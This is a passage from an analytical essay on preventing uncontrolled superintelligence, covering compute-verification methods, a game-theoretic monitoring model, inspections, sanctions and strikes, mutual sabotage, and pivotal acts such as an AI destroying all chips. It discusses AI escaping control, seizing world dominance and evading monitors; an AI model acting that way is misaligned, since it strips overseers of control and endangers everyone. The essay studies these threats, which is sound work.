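| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many FLOP a chip has performed | Needs research |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the declared run took place | Needs research |
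| Secure areas inside chips | Whether a chip ran a particular program | Needs research |
| Cryptographic approval by several governments | Whether every party agreed to a run | Speculative |

These are one author's judgements from published work, and classified research may be further ahead. Apart from inspections, the methods best suited to a treaty are mostly the least developed. Classification software, for instance, has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. The H100 chip already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging.

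Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip monitoring, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, such chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that between 2032 and 2036, chip production may stop being concentrated enough to impose the new designs.

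An agreement signed before then would have to rely on inspectors and on devices attached to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles.

A state can subvert monitoring of chips it owns in buildings it controls. Ansari therefore thinks the monitoring equipment should be "tamper-evident", meaning that interference leaves traces for inspectors to find, even if the equipment can't prevent it.

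### The model in "Agreements Have a Clock"

Gan's model connects the amount of monitoring two countries need with the time they have to react. It works as follows.

A leader and a follower six months behind agree to freeze their AI capabilities but continue safety research. Both keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. Their research capacity doubles only every twelve months because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

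In a secret advance, the follower starts developing again while the leader stays frozen. The follower progresses through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress but fades as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the country still pausing gets 0.6.

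Monitoring intensity, *m*, is the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret advance. If the catch-up time is *w* months, the chance that nobody notices in time is *q* = *e*^(−*mw*).

*Penalty.* If the compliant country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1.0, the payoff from racing.

Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5.

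This gives *q* ≤ 68%, which is where Gan's 32% detection threshold comes from. It also means *mw* must be at least 0.383. With twelve months to react, *m* must be at least about 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to expose a violation.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27*m*. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 0.056. At that limit, deterrence works only if the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months, because the follower has more chips for the same task. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would lose more from monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

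### Rivals with equal computing power

In one case, Gan's paper compares two different followers on the first day of a pause. One has a catch-up time of 4.4 months and the other 12.0 months, so the first requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Growth in computing during the pause does not cause this difference.

| Months into the pause | Original follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed | Catch-up time with the leader's computing | Monitoring needed |
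|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.0 | 4.4 months | 2.7 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.4 | 2.4 months | 5.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 2.1 | 1.2 months | 9.8 |

The monitoring columns are multiples of what the original follower requires on the first day. Waiting two years roughly doubles that requirement.

Two changes cut the follower's catch-up time from 12.0 months to 4.4. If the follower relies entirely on its own research, with half the leader's computing, the time falls to 6.0 months because its progress no longer slows as the gap closes. If it also has as much computing as the leader, the time falls to 4.4 months because it can repeat the leader's last six months of research with more chips than the leader had at the time.

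The second figure is easy to check. Set today's research capacity at 1. Since capacity doubles every year, the leader's work over the past six months is proportional to 1 − 2^(−1/2), and the follower's work over the next *T* months to 2^(*T*/12) − 1. Setting these equal gives

*T* = 12 log₂(2 − 2^(−1/2)) ≈ 4.4 months.

The required monitoring is inversely proportional to the catch-up time, and 12.0 divided by 4.4 is about 2.7. Two countries this closely matched could never make an agreement at Gan's prices. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start one, but by the same formula it would last only about five months.

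### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that computing keeps growing. If it doubles every three months, the original agreement lasts 10.9 months instead of 18.9. If it doesn't grow at all, the catch-up time never falls. A cap on chip production, like the one in the MIRI draft, could stop or at least slow that fall. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can hold back a given capability indefinitely while chips and methods improve. They would use the time it provides to prepare defences, and they consider limits on chip production a costly way to gain more time.

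Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence supports the values behind them. The model also assumes that every finding is true and that the compliant country restarts immediately. A two-month delay shortens the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9.

Another assumption is that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But if the leader restarts after the full three-year pause, it still reaches the final level of capability first. If only that final level matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating.

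The penalty also has to be believable. In the payoffs above, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of the same race the chance is 80%, and at that level the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race. No amount of monitoring deters a follower who knows this. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough for the threat to work, but the agreement is then stable only until month 10.4.

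### Inspections and military secrets

Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. His model leaves this out because its monitoring cost covers only resources, but a security cost is fairly simple to add. If it rises in proportion to the amount of monitoring, an agreement becomes impossible from the first day once the two costs together exceed 47 per unit. The resource cost is already 27, so a security cost three-quarters as large would prevent any deal.

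States may accept some kinds of openness more easily than others. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this could have helped an attacker. The location of a data centre is a similar secret. The models inside it are more sensitive, because an inspector who copied the weights would give the rival what both sides were competing to build.

Computers could do the sensitive part of the inspection. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that human inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can check a program line by line to confirm that it reports only whether a test was passed. He proposes a neutral data centre that both states oversee. A state would run its work privately at home and record hashes of its data as it went. It would later bring the data to the neutral site, where the hashes would show whether the data were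 genuine and the agreed tests would run without revealing the data.

The inspecting state has secrets to protect too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass.

The non-profit OpenMined has run a small demonstration of mutual privacy with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It used confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data hidden while a program uses it. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Until something stronger exists, governments will be tempted to exempt their military data centres, which would leave rivals unable to check some of the sites they fear most.

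### How much assurance is enough?

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verification does not have to catch every violation. A state that secretly breaks an agreement wants to stay hidden, so a good enough chance of exposure can deter it. The argument is much weaker for a state that is about to finish a dangerous system and no longer cares who finds out.

Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence in a rival's compliance as a level that a government might consider sufficient. That is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose a government starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and its inspectors would catch 60% of cheats. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises to

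0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 91%.

The government is now over 90% confident that its rival is complying, even though its inspectors miss four in ten violations. Most of that confidence came from its initial trust in the rival, which a more suspicious government wouldn't have.

Prevention requires that attempts fail, so the detection rate matters more than anyone's confidence. Catching 90% of secret advances within twelve months would take about six times as much monitoring as Gan's deterrence threshold requires. At his prices, that much monitoring would cost each country nearly three and a half times what it gains by cooperating. Monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper before both countries would pay for it at the start of a pause, and about 86% cheaper after two years of growth in computing.

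## Stopping a state or company that breaks the rules

Catching a violator helps only if someone can stop it before it builds uncontrolled superintelligence. Whether that is possible depends on who the violator is and what the others are prepared to do.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a sequence of responses that starts with denying chips to outsiders and ends with sabotage or air strikes. The table compares these responses with breakout time, using the earlier illustrative assumption that a dangerous system takes 50,000 advanced chips running for a year. It also assumes that doubling the number of chips always halves the time.

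| Chips the violator controls | Breakout time | Responses that could work in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 years | Inspection, seizure, sabotage, strikes, perhaps sanctions |
| 60,000 | 10 months | Inspection, seizure, sabotage, strikes |
| 100,000 | 6 months | Inspection, seizure, sabotage, strikes |
| 700,000 | 26 days | Sabotage or strikes that someone has prepared in advance |

Any time the violator spends undetected comes out of these figures.

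### From export controls to air strikes

Export controls have to work before a violation starts. Under the MIRI draft, states outside the agreement couldn't obtain AI chips or the equipment to make them. This lengthens breakout time for a small state with no chip industry, but it doesn't affect chips the state already has. The controls do much less to slow a country like China that can make its own chips, and smuggling weakens them further. At the rate Epoch AI estimates chips were smuggled into China in 2024, a single buyer who got all of them would have 50,000 in under four months.

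MIRI's proposal sets deadlines for diplomatic pressure. A government that suspects another of breaking the rules can send it a complaint, which the accused must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The accuser can then ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the Executive Council approves, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The process takes about six days plus the Council's deliberations, which is fast enough for all but the largest clusters. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modeled the procedure, allows up to ten days for the answer alone.

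The weak point is that the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or order the violator to give up hardware. These orders work better against companies than against states, because a company's government can seize its chips and arrest its managers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a monitored facility from a single point, which might take hours. But a government that has expelled the inspectors can leave the power on. A company protected by a government is therefore as hard to stop as that government.

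Sanctions are slower. The draft lists trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia all have vetoes. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not agree to the limits that ended most of them until 2015. A violator with 10,000 chips would have finished four years before that agreement. Sanctions suit a small state that is still collecting chips, or one that gives in much sooner than Iran did.

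The last resort in the MIRI draft is a Protective Action, which could be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips, or a military strike on AI hardware. Any member state may take one if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start, whether or not the target has joined the agreement. In an emergency, the state may skip the milder steps. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

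The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to act before an attack.

Force can be quick once a government has decided to use it. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed Iran's Fordow enrichment plant nine days after Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites. But both countries had watched those sites for years. States that started planning only after inspectors reported a violation could easily use up the 26 days that a very large data centre would need. Force works best against a small state, or a company sheltering in one, that has a few known sites and no powerful ally.

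### Did the Osirak strike delay Iraq's programme or drive it?

Force may also make a government more determined. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Supporters of the strike point out that Iraq lost that route to a bomb and still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the Gulf War ten years later.

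Critics reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the strike, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered its full extent only after Iraq lost the war in 1991. These critics conclude that the strike led Iraq to expand a limited effort and hide it.

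Both sides could be partly right, since a strike can close one route and increase the effort on another. The dispute continues because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor.

A government that lost a large data centre could rebuild in secret. It would still have its researchers and probably copies of its code, and it could spread its remaining chips among sites too small for satellites to find reliably. Suppose a strike destroys a cluster of 100,000 chips and the government assembles 20,000 others at such sites. Its breakout time rises from six months to two and a half years, but the other states no longer know where its chips are. The strike gains them two years, provided they can find the new sites in that time or stop the government from acquiring more chips.

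### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might also use the threat of force without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that no great power would let a rival gain sole possession of superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Each state would therefore hold back, knowing that others would sabotage its project, perhaps by secretly corrupting its training runs or, if that failed, by destroying its data centres.

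They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. The likeness is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a project it fears. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that states might be unable to retaliate reliably or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM requires neither, because the risk of losing the project can deter a state even if it never learns who the saboteur was.

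MAIM is partly a prediction. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* summarises it as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts this would happen by default but thinks governments should be able to set up such a system if they need it.

For the threat to prevent a dangerous project, four things have to be true:

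- Other states can see how far the project has got.
- They can recognise the point at which they should act.
- An attack would stop the project or delay it for a long time.
- The attack would not grow into a wider war.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) traces the idea of enforcement by force to a 2023 article by Yudkowsky, who wanted countries to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It identifies a key assumption, that there is some level of progress others can detect and interrupt in time.

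**Visible progress.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, that it would be very hard to know when a rival's project had become dangerous. They add that each side would watch the other obsessively and might start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are probably right about the danger, but that doesn't show threats would work while visibility remains poor.

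Governments also need to believe the threat. Mowshowitz says every major player must be confident that its rivals take superintelligence seriously and would act. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise warns that there may always be someone who doesn't understand the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as security officials understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

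**A recognisable red line.** Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest acting against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years in most projections, and that with enough transparency states could agree on an earlier red line.

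They also argue that a line needn't be exact. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line is. But everyone can see when a power grid goes down, whereas AI systems could take over research gradually inside a company, with no single event for a rival to notice. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much easier to recognise and comes far earlier. A violator with 100,000 chips would cross it in about six hours but would still need months to reach the dangerous system in the table.

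**An effective attack.** Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the chip supply for months or years. Mowshowitz doubts that sabotage would reliably cause even a few months' delay, since developers keep backups and AI systems will get better at catching errors. If each attack delays a nearly finished project by four months, holding it back for ten years would take about thirty attacks.

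Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state that halts its project loses it, and a state that carries on and suffers an attack also loses it, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *D* whatever the state would lose in an attack besides the project itself. Carrying on is worthwhile if

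(1 − *p*)*V* > *pD*.

If *D* is zero, the threat deters nobody unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *p* is 90%, halting is the better choice as long as *D* exceeds one-ninth of *V*. If *p* is 50%, *D* has to exceed all of *V*, which could be enormous for a government that expects to dominate the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM helps even if it doesn't deter the rival, because the rival must spend money on defences instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate gives others a stronger case for acting. This would slow the project, but the prevention target requires stopping it.

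**Limited escalation.** Supporters of MAIM want states to agree on a ladder of responses, starting with mild sabotage, and to build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of otherwise disrupting their rivals. RAND's critics think a standing threat to attack makes war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* finds that both deterrence and racing raise the risk of escalation. It expects deterrence to be temporary because hardware and methods keep improving. It also suggests that AI systems built to favour one country and police its rivals might be more prone to seek power.

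The RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its data centres so that an attacker could not disable them all. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so there would be no single moment when one side could disarm the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience and explicitly does not try to restrict the pace of AI.

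These plans might well reduce the risk of war, but they make the prevention target harder to reach, because dispersing and hiding data centres makes them harder for a treaty partner to inspect or shut down as well as harder for an enemy to bomb. Mazarr's plan is also weakest against loss of control, since a system that escapes its developers' control can threaten both countries even if neither has gained an advantage over the other.

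### A violator with nuclear weapons

The MIRI draft's precedents for using force are all attacks on Iraq or Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. A nuclear power could respond to a strike on its data centres with a nuclear attack. Mazarr also says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader thinks a rival's project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, and that a strike would certainly stop it but has a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war. The strike is worthwhile only if nuclear war would be less than half as bad as loss of control. A leader who expects loss of control to cause human extinction might accept the risk of war, but one who considers the danger speculative would not, and the rival probably knows this.

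The United States and China are harder to stop than other nuclear powers because they have the most chips and therefore the shortest breakout times. Each can also block inspections and Security Council sanctions. North Korea has nuclear weapons but few known chips, so other states have more time to cut off its supplies. Secret sabotage is the most plausible form of force against a nuclear power because it is less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, but it may delay a breakout by only months.

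A state close to building superintelligence is even harder to deter. RAND's critics note that whoever builds it first may be able to block any attack, so a violator that is nearly finished has a strong reason to hurry.

### Keeping, limiting or dismantling the chips

Countries could make enforcement easier by limiting how many chips a violator would start with. By Epoch AI's figures, China has roughly two million H100-equivalents, counting smuggled chips. If all of them worked on one project with perfect efficiency, they would reach 50,000 chip-years in about nine days. Capping each country at 100,000 chips would raise this breakout time to six months, and a cap of 20,000 would raise it to two and a half years. The extra time would let other states verify a violation and agree on a response.

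Better training methods would reduce the gain. If the computing required falls threefold each year, then after two years the cap of 20,000 chips would give a breakout time of only a little over three months.

Dismantling the chips and their factories would raise the breakout time to perhaps a decade or more. This gain would last longer, because better training methods don't make it much quicker to build a chip factory. Better methods do reduce the number of chips the factory has to produce, though, and make any hidden chips more useful. A country that secretly kept 60,000 chips would still have a breakout time of ten months at most.

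The MIRI draft keeps the chips, so it relies on governments being willing to act against a violator. It is most doubtful that they would act against a nuclear power. Iran took nine years to accept a deal under UN sanctions. If other states would not dare to strike, similar sanctions would have time to work only if the chips had been dismantled.

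## Prevention by one dominant actor: decisive advantage and pivotal acts

Sanctions and air strikes are weak tools against a nuclear power because the enforcers aren't much stronger than the violator. An actor far stronger than everyone else could stop any AI project, whether or not the project's owners had signed a treaty. Some of the oldest plans in AI safety depend on such an actor, and in most of them its strength comes from AI.

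### Decisive strategic advantage and singletons

The two standard terms, "decisive strategic advantage" and "singleton", come from Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other strengths, large enough for "complete world domination". Such a lead could produce a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can both prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

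A singleton could be a democratic or dictatorial world government, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists avoiding dangerous arms races first among these. He considers a singleton a plausible result of a decisive lead in AI, because the leader could use its technology to stop others from catching up.

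The leader might also be unwilling to use its advantage to stop others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it never used its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. It had few bombs at first, so its advantage may not have been decisive.

The prevention target requires less power than a singleton has, since an actor can block one technology without controlling taxes. In practice the difference may be small, because nuclear-armed governments might fight to keep their AI projects, and an actor able to overrule them all would already have most of a singleton's power. A singleton also doesn't guarantee that the target is met, since an uncontrolled superintelligence that had taken over the world would itself be a singleton.

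The dominant actor can stop everyone else in time or take away their chips, so the others pass the test on timing or resources. Nobody can do the same to the dominant actor, so if it builds superintelligence, it can pass only on the control condition. The arrangement therefore depends on whether one actor can control its own systems.

### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" comes from Yudkowsky's entries for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Since late 2021, researchers have used the term for events that secure a good outcome or make one drastically more likely.

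The definition is strict because people are tempted to stretch it. Someone studying unemployment among truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Each of these effects may be real, but the study is one small influence among thousands.

Arbital explains pivotal acts with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. Cards are dealt until an ace appears. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important, but one that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. Meeting the prevention target for ten years is like stopping the dealing for ten years, which only postpones the result if the deck is the same when dealing resumes.

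The prevention target is a state of the world, and only some pivotal acts would bring it about. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each of them gets about 27 years to work on alignment every day. This would greatly improve the odds of a good outcome, but it wouldn't by itself stop a rival from building uncontrolled superintelligence.

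| Event | Does it meet the prevention target? | Is it a pivotal act? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI destroys all AI chips and chip factories | Yes, until someone can rebuild them | Yes, if people use the time to improve their odds |
| Fifty uploaded researchers work at 10,000 times normal speed | No | Yes |
| A world government closely monitors dangerous technology | Yes, if the monitoring works and the government obeys its own rules | Arbital treats it as borderline |
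| An AI cures cancer | No | No |

The rest of this section uses "pivotal act" in the narrower sense of a single action that removes the danger from other AI projects.

MIRI (2017) built its strategy around such an act, working backwards from a good long-run future. It thought humanity would need a long stable period to plan that future, which first required ending the "acute risk period", the time when AI could cause a catastrophe within decades. MIRI thought this would take some powerful technology, and expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better, to be the most likely way to develop that technology in time.

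The AGI would have only the capabilities needed for that job, because MIRI expected each extra capability to make alignment harder. The project building it would need trustworthy leaders, strong security, secrecy about its research and a long enough lead over competitors to give it time for safety work. MIRI believed no existing project met all its conditions.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky gave the bluntest version of the case in June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. It runs roughly as follows:

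1. Other projects will follow the first. AI chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
2. A safe, weak system doesn't stop them. A sponge is perfectly safe, but building one won't prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later.
3. Stopping every other project takes enormous power, because their owners don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them.
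4. An AI with that much power can't be safe merely because it is weak. It must be able to kill everyone, and its builders must have designed it so that it doesn't.

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train most AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, because tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over a complicated world, which would be needlessly hard to make safe. He uses the example to slightly overestimate the power a real pivotal act would need, and to expose alignment plans that wouldn't work on a system that strong. He also chose something this concrete to be frank. Critch (2022) objected in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a laboratory planning such an act would frighten its rivals into hurrying. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that vague proposals sound less scary but aren't.

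The first step has held up fairly well. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by three to seven months, depending on the measure, so two years may be too long an estimate. But Yudkowsky himself states an exception. Restraint by the leading actors only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. He considered such a halt hopeless in 2022. The 2025 MIRI draft is an attempt to bring it about by treaty.

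The claim that no weak pivotal act exists is based on people having looked for one without success and on there being no particular reason why one should exist. That is decent evidence but not proof. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could be very good at finding software flaws but very bad at running a war. Such a system might be able to sabotage data centres around the world without being able to take over. Yudkowsky expects dangerous abilities to arrive together, since the methods that teach a red car to drive also work for a blue one. Even if he is wrong, sabotage might delay a well-prepared project by only a few months.

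The argument's third step assumes that the other projects resist, and this assumption matters more than he allows. If the governments that control most of the chips want to stop, they can inspect data centres and cut their power without superhuman AI, and a fairly weak AI could make the inspections cheaper. Carlsmith's waystations include AI that helps negotiate, monitor and enforce a pause, though he adds that AI may not help much if the main obstacle is political will. So the argument is strong against plans to stop *unwilling* great powers with a harmless system, but much weaker against a treaty that those powers want.

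MIRI itself turned towards policy in 2023. The release of ChatGPT had brought much more public discussion of extinction from AI, and MIRI had since come to think governments might act.

### The circularity problem

A ban on uncontrolled superintelligence is supposed to protect people while they work out how to control one. If enforcing the ban takes a superintelligence, its owner must already know how to control it.

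This plan is logically consistent. One careful project might learn to control its system while five careless ones do not, and the careful project could then stop the others. But the best argument for aiming at prevention is that it can work *before* anyone has solved alignment, and that argument doesn't apply to this plan.

How sure of its system should a project be before using it? Let *a* be the chance that the enforcing AI stays under control, *s* the chance that it then stops everyone else, and *B* the chance that humanity survives if nobody tries. Assume that losing control is fatal, that success brings safety, and that a failed attempt with a controlled AI leaves the odds where they were. Trying is better when

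*a*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*B*] > *B*.

If *s* is 80%, a project that thinks humanity has a 30% chance without the act should go ahead if it is more than 35% sure of controlling its AI. A project that thinks humanity has an 80% chance should go ahead only if it is more than 83% sure. The most pessimistic builders would therefore accept the most dangerous AI, and they would be risking everyone else's lives as well as their own. Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, writes that he would accept a system with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

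The usual reply is that a limited job needs less alignment than a general one. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts two designs. A "sovereign" pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement, so its makers have to get its values right. A task-directed AGI carries out orders of limited scope, which should be easier to make safe for several reasons:

- It can ask its users what they mean, before and during the job.
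- It needs only enough power for the job.
- The job ends, so the system has no reason to keep gathering resources.
- Its makers have to describe one task, which may be much simpler than describing everything people value.

Even so, the entry suggests only that this might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In a discussion on the same page, Yudkowsky gave a more than 50% chance that a sovereign is much harder to build. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that requiring human instructions adds little safety relative to its drawbacks.

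Preventing superintelligence is hard to define as a limited task, meaning one that an AI can finish and then stop, such as painting one car pink. An AI that must ensure nobody anywhere builds a superintelligence faces opponents who hide and adapt, and it can always make success slightly more certain by watching more people or seizing more machines. Its owners could instead order it to destroy a list of known data centres. The AI could finish that job, but it would not address hidden sites, which are the hardest part of the problem.

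A system that can build machines to destroy every chip is dangerous because it could also build machines for other purposes. Its owners can't rehearse the task either. Yudkowsky points out that people would notice a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs. The owners have to train the system on safer problems, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to a very different situation on the first real attempt.

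Limiting the task therefore reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. The builders no longer have to solve alignment for every possible system or specify an ideal future. They still need one extremely capable system they can trust, and they have to build it before a rival builds one that can't be trusted. If they can achieve the same result with weaker AI and ordinary state power, they avoid the circularity but lose most of the advantage that was supposed to make them dominant.

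### A coalition of democracies

The national version replaces the single laboratory with a group of allied states. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy. Democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing their supply chains, building quickly, and denying adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. They would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share its other benefits with countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

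This is a more attractive route to dominance than a secret act by one company because it relies on existing governments and gives rivals something in return for stopping. The export controls have also begun, though they are leaky.

The entente strategy doesn't meet the prevention target while the race is on. A rival that is a year behind can still build an uncontrolled superintelligence a year later. The coalition has to use its lead to stop the rival or win its agreement, and it also needs the lead for safety work. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs nine months to make its own system controllable. If it does all the safety work, the rival overtakes it. If export controls stretch the lead to eighteen months, it has nine months left after the safety work to persuade or compel the rival. The case for the entente depends heavily on whether the lead would be long enough for both tasks,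 and on whether the coalition would use any of it for safety work.

A lead over China also does not restrain companies inside the coalition. American laboratories compete with one another, and a careless one could lose control of its system even while the coalition was well ahead. The entente would need strict rules for its own members, which would slow the rapid building its lead depends on. Amodei runs one of the companies that would do the building, which is a reason to scrutinize his claim that they should build quickly.

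In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Rivals could also sabotage a bid for dominance, as supporters of MAIM predict.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on caution, though he still wants democracies to keep the lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued in the essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and he favoured chip controls on China, safety research and transparency rules. In *Policy on the AI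 Exponential*, published that June, he worried that politics moves far too slowly for the technology. If he is right, that is also a problem for the entente, whose governments would have to turn a short lead into a stable settlement.

### Would one act be enough?

The phrase "pivotal act" suggests a single deed after which people can relax. Destroying the world's AI chips shows why that is unlikely.

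The world has roughly 20 million AI chips. Sales double every nine months, so about half of those chips are less than nine months old. Factories have therefore made about 37,000 a day over that period. If an AI burned every chip but spared the factories, a government that took all their output would have 500,000 new chips in two weeks. On the earlier assumption that a dangerous system needs 50,000 chips for a year, that government could finish building one about seven weeks after the chips burned, provided its data centres still had power.

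Destroying the factories as well might gain a decade or more, but if training methods kept improving, even the first few chips from a rebuilt factory could be dangerous. The actor would have to keep watching for new factories, and probably for new kinds of computer.

The dominant actor could instead repeat the pivotal act whenever the danger returned. If each act bought two years and carried a 5% risk of losing control of the AI, covering a decade would take five acts, with about a 77% chance of keeping control through all five. Leaving an enforcing AI running would avoid repeated launches, but the actor would then have to keep it under control continuously, including through every upgrade.

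A pivotal act can end the need for enforcement only if people use the time it gives them to make themselves safe. That is why Arbital's preferred version prevents hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", and why MIRI's 2017 plan placed a stable period after the act. The uploaded researchers might need only weeks, but ordinary researchers might need decades, and the dominant actor would have to stay dominant throughout. Bostrom thinks that good enough surveillance and other security technology could make a singleton permanently stable. That would solve the enforcement problem but might leave nobody able to end the enforcement.

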